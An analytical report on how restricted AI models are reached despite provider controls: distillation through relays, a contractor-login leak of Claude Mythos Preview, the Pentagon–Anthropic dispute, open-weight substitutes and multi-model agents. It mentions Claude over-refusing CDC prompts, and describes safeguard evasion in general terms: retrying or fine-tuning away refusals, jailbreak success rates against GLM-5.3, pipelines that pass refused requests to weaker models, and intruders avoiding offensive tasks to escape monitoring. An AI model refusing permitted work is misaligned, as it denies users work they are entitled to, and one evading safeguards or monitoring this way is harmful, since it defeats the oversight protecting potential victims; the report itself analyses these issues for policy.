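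Relays make such mistakes more likely because they can mix distillation requests with other customers' traffic. Altering every answer on a suspicious account could then affect a student who happened to share it. Serious distillers may also notice the altered answers, since the agencies report that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures.

Sharing information between companies has fewer side effects but faces legal and commercial obstacles. CNAS notes that a relay can't hide the prompts themselves. But a distiller can spread prompts over several platforms, and cloud companies promise customers not to pass customer prompts to model developers. US companies are also unsure whether they can share this information under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits disclosing customers' communications.

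CNAS proposes that the companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from prompts, so they can find matching prompts without revealing the text. It wants the government to confirm that this is legal. But a simple hash changes completely when one word of the prompt changes, and the prompts Anthropic described came in many variations, so the companies would need a method that also recognises near matches.

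### Whether relays exist for distillation

The agencies present relays mainly as a tool of Chinese AI companies, but Qian describes a trade with a wide range of customers. CNAS supports Qian on this point, although it is just as worried about distillation as the agencies are. It describes a broad base of developers and researchers whose purchases pay for the infrastructure that distillers then use. The top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has made more than 50,000 sales, which looks like retail trade rather than a few labs buying in bulk.

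Most relays would therefore probably exist even if nobody distilled anything. Distillation could still make up much of their traffic, because one lab can send more requests than a great many students combined. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, for example, equal those of 13,000 customers who send 1,000 requests each. CNAS doesn't estimate what share of the traffic is distillation.

Ordinary use and distillation also overlap. If a relay sells its logs, as Anthropic alleges happened in the SenseTime case, a programmer's request for help with a bug can become training data without her knowledge. AI companies also use other companies' models for ordinary work. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. Counting every exchange from a lab as distillation would therefore overstate how much training data it collected.

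Closing relays would hurt ordinary users more reliably than it would hurt distillers. A student may have no other way to reach Claude, but a large company can open cloud accounts, share subscriptions or go through an aggregator. The agencies report that Chinese labs already do all three.

### How much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on US models. Kratsios conceded in April that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

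The volume of data is the most concrete evidence, but CNAS overstates what it shows. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of R1, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good solutions. CNAS writes that even divided among the three companies, the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but an equal share would be about 8 to 21 times larger.

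The shares also differed widely. If the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's came to between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. MiniMax's came to roughly 120 to 310 billion, which is a lot for fine-tuning but small compared with the trillions of tokens used to pre-train a frontier model on general text.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data acquired through distillation. Buying the data Anthropic detected would add little to that total. At $40 per million tokens, the list price for Fable 5.2's output, 3.6 billion tokens would cost about $144,000, less than 3% of the published figure. The real bill may be much higher, because Anthropic counted only the Claude traffic it had detected.

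The amount of text copied is a poor measure of its value, however. A model's grade of an answer may be only a few tokens long, but thousands of reliable grades can guide another model's training on problems where its developer has no other way to check the answers. Distillers can also target the skills that are hardest to learn from public text. CNAS reports that in Epoch AI's limited measurements of public models, distillation meaningfully improved scores on particular benchmarks.

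CNAS relies on indirect evidence for the rest. It argues that competitive companies wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them, and it quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who has urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that the companies gain something from distillation, but it doesn't show how much they would lose without it.

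A proper test of distillation's effect would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders lack the Chinese companies' models and data, and the hundreds of millions of dollars that such runs would cost. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to US ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to extract or because their developers concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

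Kimi K3 shows why "core" is probably too strong. Fable 5 was only weeks old when Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying it, and K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights). Moonshot could hardly have trained a model that large from scratch on Fable's answers in that time. More likely, it used them to refine a model it had already largely built, perhaps with help from older US models. Refining a model this way still requires a strong base model, a lot of computing power and skilled engineers.

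Abilities copied through distillation can spread to other developers. Moonshot released K3 as an open model, and CNAS points out that other Chinese developers can freely distill from a model that has absorbed US capabilities. They don't need a relay or a Claude account, and Anthropic would see none of their requests.

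## Access through contractors, vendors and partners

Most relays run on accounts that the provider would close if it knew their purpose, but contractors, vendors and business partners have access that the provider gave them deliberately. The provider needs other companies to test its models, sell them and build products on them. Someone the provider would have turned away can get access through any of these companies.

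This can happen in three ways:

- Someone at an approved company shares a login, or an outsider steals it.
- A partner sells the model under its own terms, which allow something that the developer's terms forbid.
- A contractor uses the model for a client that the developer would refuse to serve, or for work it wouldn't allow.

Of these routes, only the use of a shared or stolen login is a security breach. A partner's customer or a contractor's client has someone's permission, and the dispute is about whose restrictions apply. Similarly, a subsidiary may buy access for a parent company that is barred from access, which Anthropic's ownership rule now covers.

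### The Mythos Preview leak

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could secure their systems before attackers had anything similar.

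On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos since the day it was announced, two weeks earlier. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or anywhere beyond that vendor. Bloomberg had further evidence from a person familiar with the matter, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it can't show what the group had done with it before.

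Bloomberg's source said that the group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. The source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the motive as curiosity about unreleased models, while SiliconANGLE adds that the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to avoid detection.

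If fear of detection did keep the group from hacking, Anthropic's monitoring worked as a deterrent but didn't find the intruders. Harmless requests don't trigger the filters, and an evaluation contractor sends strange prompts as part of its job, so odd traffic from its environment would probably look normal. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the group still had access, so neither Anthropic nor the vendor had shut it out in two weeks.

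David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even with Red Team Access's cap of 75 users per organisation, 50 organisations could have 3,750 users between them. That total excludes contractors who test the model, because they need access for a different reason from the customers.

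Lindner also concluded, without offering evidence, that if a random forum could get in, China already had. The worry is reasonable because a foreign intelligence service has far more resources than a group of hobbyists, but we can't tell from the leak whether any such service tried to get in.

The incident weakened the case for a restricted release, which depended on defenders having the model first. A few curious users probably reduced the defenders' head start only slightly. A criminal group with the same login could have reduced it much more, and Anthropic would have been relying on its monitoring to catch the attack.

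### OpenAI's models at the Pentagon

In 2023, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including weapons development and "military and warfare". That year, the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft, according to a March 2026 WIRED story that Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, sells the models through its Azure OpenAI cloud service.

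WIRED relied on unnamed sources for its account of the testing. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that Azure OpenAI became available to the US government in 2023 and said that Microsoft's terms of service applied to it. The spokesperson didn't say exactly when the Pentagon got access, but noted that the service wasn't approved for top-secret work until 2025. Any authorised testing in 2023 must therefore have involved less sensitive material. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft immediately answered Gizmodo's questions.

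If Microsoft is right about the terms, OpenAI's ban applied to OpenAI's own customers but not to Microsoft's, and the Pentagon broke no rule by testing the models. But this is only Microsoft's account, and the wording of its agreement with OpenAI would be better evidence. Even if OpenAI's policy did apply, it isn't clear that the Pentagon broke it, because the policy prohibited an activity rather than a type of customer, and a defence department that uses a model to summarise procurement rules is arguably not engaged in warfare.

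The Pentagon may have gone to Microsoft to avoid OpenAI's ban, as Gizmodo's headline suggests by calling the arrangement a workaround, or it may simply have tried a new product from one of its big existing suppliers. Either way, OpenAI publicly ruled out military use while its partner Microsoft offered the same models to the military.

OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. When The Intercept (2024) reported the change, critics Lucy Suchman and Sarah Myers West both pointed to OpenAI's close partnership with Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools. Suchman thought the new wording might avoid the question of military contracting by focusing on weapons.

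OpenAI has since become a direct supplier. In June 2025 it announced a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it put a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, for unclassified work. Later that month it agreed to supply models for classified systems.

Nobody in the 2023 tests used a false name or a borrowed login, so better detection wouldn't have prevented them. OpenAI knew that Microsoft resold its models, and could have asked Microsoft to impose the same ban on its own customers, much as Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to people who reach Claude through cloud companies. Microsoft might not have agreed, given how much business it does with the military.

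### Claude, Palantir and the Maduro raid

A contractor can also use a model on a client's behalf, or build it into a system the client runs. The developer may then know little about what the model is used for. The best-known dispute of this kind involves Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Palantir supplied Claude to the Pentagon under a partnership with Anthropic.

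In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The military used Claude during the operation, not just to prepare for it, according to sources in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Anthropic wouldn't comment on specific operations. A source familiar with its talks with the Pentagon said Anthropic was confident that the military had always complied with the company's usage policy.

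The Pentagon's suppliers had agreed to a different policy from Anthropic's public one. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* notes that the public policy forbids promoting violence and restricts "battlefield management applications". The best account of the policy the suppliers agreed to is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit that followed.

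According to the court, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partners' platforms since March 2025. The policy for these partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of AI to kill without human control.

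Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two bans and could rely only on the contract. After it handed the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

The trouble started when an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid, according to a senior official cited in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later described his alarm on a podcast. He wondered what would happen if a guardrail or a refusal stopped the software in "the next fight", and he took the worry to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Ma (2026),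 in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*.

Anthropic called the inquiry routine. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that when Hegseth raised it at a meeting on February 24, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had expressed concerns to Palantir or discussed the raid beyond standard operating conversations.

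The court record mentions an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor about a military operation. It names neither the vendor nor the operation, but the details match. The record doesn't establish what the executive meant, and the question might have been about Claude's reliability, the law or ethics. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and his own memo called it "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to it.

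Both sides therefore agree that the operation that set off the dispute broke no rule. Anthropic was also willing to have the Pentagon as a client, since the two had a direct agreement worth up to $200 million. They disagreed about which restrictions should apply in future. The episode still showed a weakness in selling through contractors. A developer that can't see what a contractor's client is doing has to ask, and in this case the Pentagon took the question as a threat.

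### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

In the fall of 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. The following January, Hegseth ordered his department to include the same condition in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon holds that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits gains a veto over operations.

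Michael also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. That would be a serious problem in combat. Claude was also the only model authorised for classified settings, so the Pentagon had no replacement ready if Anthropic withdrew. Michael wanted several suppliers on identical terms.

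Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

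It is unclear how much the surveillance ban mattered in practice. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said there was "never a sense" that the Pentagon would use AI products for domestic surveillance (Mathews 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'*). If he was right, accepting the ban would have changed little for the Pentagon in the short term, so Anthropic would have gained little by insisting on it. But Palantir does business with both sides, so Karp had good reason to play down the conflict.

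Some of the government's fears about Anthropic's control over Claude were better founded than others. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable the model during an operation. Government lawyers later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor, and the court found it undisputed that the company had no such access.

The lawyers still argued that Anthropic could build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it. This argument is harder to dismiss, because the effects of training remain in the model's weights after delivery. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude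 model before deploying it. Those tests should catch obvious refusals, but they might miss a subtle bias.

### The ban and its effect on contractors

Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage government systems. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to switch, and in March it was still using Claude in the war with Iran, as Ma reports.

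The Pentagon used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to make every defence contractor boycott the company.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

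On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

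Contractors had to deal with the ban before any court ruled on it. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Karp said in March that Palantir's products were integrated with Claude and would probably work with other models in future (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026).

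Replacing the model in a live product is easier than dealing with work already done with its help. Software that a contractor wrote with Claude keeps running after the contractor loses access to Claude, and may contain no record of which model helped write it. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

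## Switching to an open-weight model

A contractor that replaces Claude with another company's closed model can lose that one too. An open-weight model is safer in this respect, because nobody can take back a copy that the contractor has already downloaded. Palantir itself has urged customers to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate", according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*

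Switching also requires no deception, whereas a relay needs accounts that aren't its customers' own, and the forum group that reached Mythos needed a contractor's login. If a security tester asks Fable for a working exploit and its safeguards intervene, she can download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ask that instead. She hasn't lied to Anthropic or broken its terms, and Anthropic could notice at most that she uses Claude less.

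She does need hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so even at one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than most laptops have. She would probably rent a server or pay a company that hosts open-weight models. A hosting company can log and filter her requests much as Anthropic does, but if she doesn't like its rules, she can run the same model elsewhere.

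### Why safeguards on downloaded models don't last

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested them.

Screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's own servers, so they don't come with the download. The model's refusals do come with it, because they are part of the weights, but a user can train the model further until it stops refusing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says refusal training is often easy to reverse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also points out that publishing the weights is permanent. If someone finds a new way past Claude's filters, Anthropic can update the filters for everyone, but Z.ai can't fix copies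 on other people's machines.

Often the user doesn't have to alter the model. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just tried again a few times. GLM-5.2, the previous Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the other tests of Chinese models also suggest that their safeguards are weak.

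AISI believes that no current method of making safeguards last guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for a user to unlock. This seems more promising for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised, than for hacking, which uses the same understanding of code as ordinary programming. A determined user could still train the model on the missing material.

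### How researchers measure the lag

If safeguards on open-weight models don't hold, the main protection for a restricted capability is the substitution lag, the time until an unrestricted model has it too. Researchers usually estimate the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, finding the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two.

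*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models with an index that combines many general tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

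In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. Barry estimated it for Epoch AI in October, using an index of hacking tests, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

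Other estimates come from AISI, Epoch AI's general index, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A LessWrong forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
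| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on its own tests | About 4 months in cybersecurity, 6 months overall |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight models since January on a general index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from the end date the researchers used to calculate the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days without any change to the model. Barry's estimate also runs to the date of measurement, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became available. The cybersecurity lag was probably about five months if counted to the release of the weights.

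The gap between open-weight models and the frontier also varies by subject, and can be smaller or larger than the overall gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. However, it compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model from February, before Mythos Preview brought a jump in hacking ability in April that left open-weight developers with much more catching up to do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

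Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting only public models suits someone deciding between Fable and Kimi, but anyone worried about how long defenders had a capability to themselves would want to count restricted models too.

### What benchmarks miss

The figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune more aggressively to well-known tests, which would explain why the LessWrong post found a longer lag on private tests. The newsletter Interconnects AI points out that averages can also hide a large weakness in one area. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

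The relay trade suggests that customers don't see Chinese open-weight models as interchangeable with Claude. Programmers in China can download the Chinese models without breaking anyone's rules, yet many pay unreliable resellers for Claude. Relay prices are very low, so this doesn't show how much extra they would pay for quality.

The benchmarks, though, understate how useful open-weight models are to someone with a forbidden purpose. The US and UK testers switch off the safeguards on US closed models to measure their maximum capabilities. A criminal using Fable gets the version with safeguards on, so if they want an exploit, an open-weight model that is six months behind but writes one is more useful than a better model that refuses.

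### Checking the lag against one test

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, can be used to check the lag on a single task. It has about 20 machines, and an attack takes 32 steps from a first foothold to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

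An open-weight model should have managed it by October or November if we add Barry's six to seven months to April, or by July if we add Raschka's three.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights by July 27, and TechInformed confirms that it later released them. If Moonshot met that date, the lag was under four months.

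Kimi K3 finished once, but the two best closed models had finished in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models. The hardest part of a separate test was to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into control of the target. Kimi K3 managed this for none of the 41 flaws, and the best models for about 20.

How much that matters depends on the target. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route to the end. An attacker on a real network like that could keep trying until one attempt worked. On a monitored network, each failure gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker and shut them out, so a one-in-ten success rate is much less useful.

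GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap soon afterwards. Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete exploits without human help. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

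### What the delay bought defenders

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Project Glasswing gave its members about five months with Mythos Preview before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Fasano and colleagues report that the members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Public records also show a rise in serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

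It isn't clear how much of this required a restricted model. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them. Other AI tools had already checked curl, a widely used program for transferring data, when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Its lead in writing exploits was much clearer, and that is the most important skill for a restriction to keep from attackers.

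Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. In open-source software, the fix can reveal the flaw, because developers often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. So a defender who spends the preparation time finding flaws but is slow to ship updates may help attackers who have an open-weight model.

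### GLM-5.2 and the June order

On the evening of June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. CAISI dates the release of the weights to June 16. Z.ai may have announced the model on June 13 and published the weights three days later.

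Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model without borders that any company could run on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the timing as a deliberate response to the order. Z.ai could have chosen the date and slogan in a day, but training the model takes longer, so it would almost certainly have released GLM-5.2 even without the order.

GLM-5.2 wasn't a full replacement for the models that Anthropic withdrew. CAISI rated its overall ability about equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. That is enough for many jobs. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, with comparable ability to carry out tasks on its own.

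There is little evidence that customers switched models because of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a large aggregator, showing that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But most of that period came before the order, and their article appeared less than three weeks after it. OpenRouter's figures also leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through AWS. They measure tokens instead of spending, which gives more weight to cheap models that people use in bulk.

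The government later reversed the order as it applied to Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order had already made foreign customers lose trust in US companies. That is plausible, since a company that has lost access overnight has good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve. A reserve model wouldn't show up in traffic figures, so the order could have changed how companies plan without changing what they use day to day.

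### Whether restricting one model is pointless

If people can get a similar model elsewhere, restricting a model seems to burden honest customers without stopping anyone else. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* made this case in June, just after the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser apply the argument to countries, saying that denying US models to foreigners pushes them towards Chinese ones. Z.ai argues that, in fairness, small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have strong defensive tools too, not just the companies Anthropic chooses.

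The argument works well for capabilities that an open-weight model already has. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, a criminal who wanted that level of help didn't need Claude. The argument works less well for the newest models, because the best closed models have kept improving. By September, restricting Mythos Preview's abilities had lost much of its value, but the best closed models were by then well ahead of it. A developer that restricts its best model protects a lead of a few months, and it has to earn that lead again with each new model.

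It is harder to say how much a few months matter. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but as "an acceleration" of existing trouble rather than a new kind of disaster. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

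A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, along with more reports of hacking, in what some people called Black October. Lambert still largely stands by his claim but says he is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software. A month or two was also a short time to judge by, because criminals need time to build a new model into their tools and victims may take months to discover a break-in.

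Lambert's argument is also a weaker case against the original restriction than it looks. By the time criminals could download GLM-5.3, defenders had spent five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. If little happened in September, that may be partly because defenders had already fixed some of those flaws. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, criminals would have had it on the same day as defenders.

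Cost protects defenders less than delay does. In AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a less reliable model needs more attempts. If an $85 run works seven times in ten and a $46 run works once in ten, each success costs about $121 with the better model and $460 with the cheaper one. That difference might matter to someone attacking thousands of small targets, but it wouldn't stop a gang that expects to collect a large ransom.

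Attackers are already using these cheaper options. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. According to CyberScoop, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This fits Lambert's idea of an acceleration. It also suggests that attackers can do a lot of damage with models well behind the frontier, and restricting the best model does not restrict access to those.

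## Agents and pipelines that use several models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can still use closed ones. An agent is software that uses a model to plan and carry out a task over many steps, such as searching files, running code and checking the result. It can call several models in one job, and so can a pipeline, which is a fixed sequence of such steps. Most people who build programs this way do it to save money or avoid interruptions. But the same design can give a user something that one provider would have refused, even if every provider enforces its own rules.

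### How a job ends up with several providers

Suppose an insurance company buys a program that checks claims. A claims handler uploads 300 pages of medical and repair records. The program uses a cheap open-weight model to sort and summarise the pages, Claude to look for contradictions in the summaries, and a Google model to translate a letter from a garage in Spain. It then gives the handler a single report.

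The savings can be large. Reading ten million tokens costs $80 with Claude Fable 5.2 and would cost $5 with a model priced at 50 cents per million. Using several providers also protects against outages, usage limits and sudden withdrawals. Customers who relied only on Fable 5 lost it overnight in June 2026, but a program set up to use a second provider could have kept running.

A program can treat a refusal like an outage and try the next model. This is often harmless. If an insurance file describes a poisoning and one model refuses to discuss doses, the claims handler still needs an answer. But the program can't distinguish a mistaken refusal from a justified one. If the next model has weaker safeguards, the user gets the answer that the first provider decided not to give, which whoever runs the program may not have intended.

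Anthropic's fallback from Fable to an Opus model is safer in this respect because Anthropic controls both models, whereas an outside program might pass a refused request to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

### Who can see what

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider | The requests it receives, its own answers, and the operator's account and server address | The rest of the job, refusals by other providers, and who the end user is |
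| The program's operator | Every request, answer and refusal, and the customer's account | What the customer does with the result |
| The end user | The task and the finished result | Which models did the work and which companies received the data |

Only the operator can see the whole job, but it may keep no logs or never read them. Someone who runs the program on their own computer is both operator and end user, so no outsider sees the whole job.

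End users can also be wrong about who receives their data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic accused Moonshot of forwarding its customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presenting the answers as its own Kimi model's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One request contained working login details tied to a Russian defence agency. If Anthropic is right, someone who thought they were using a Chinese model sent those details to a US company.

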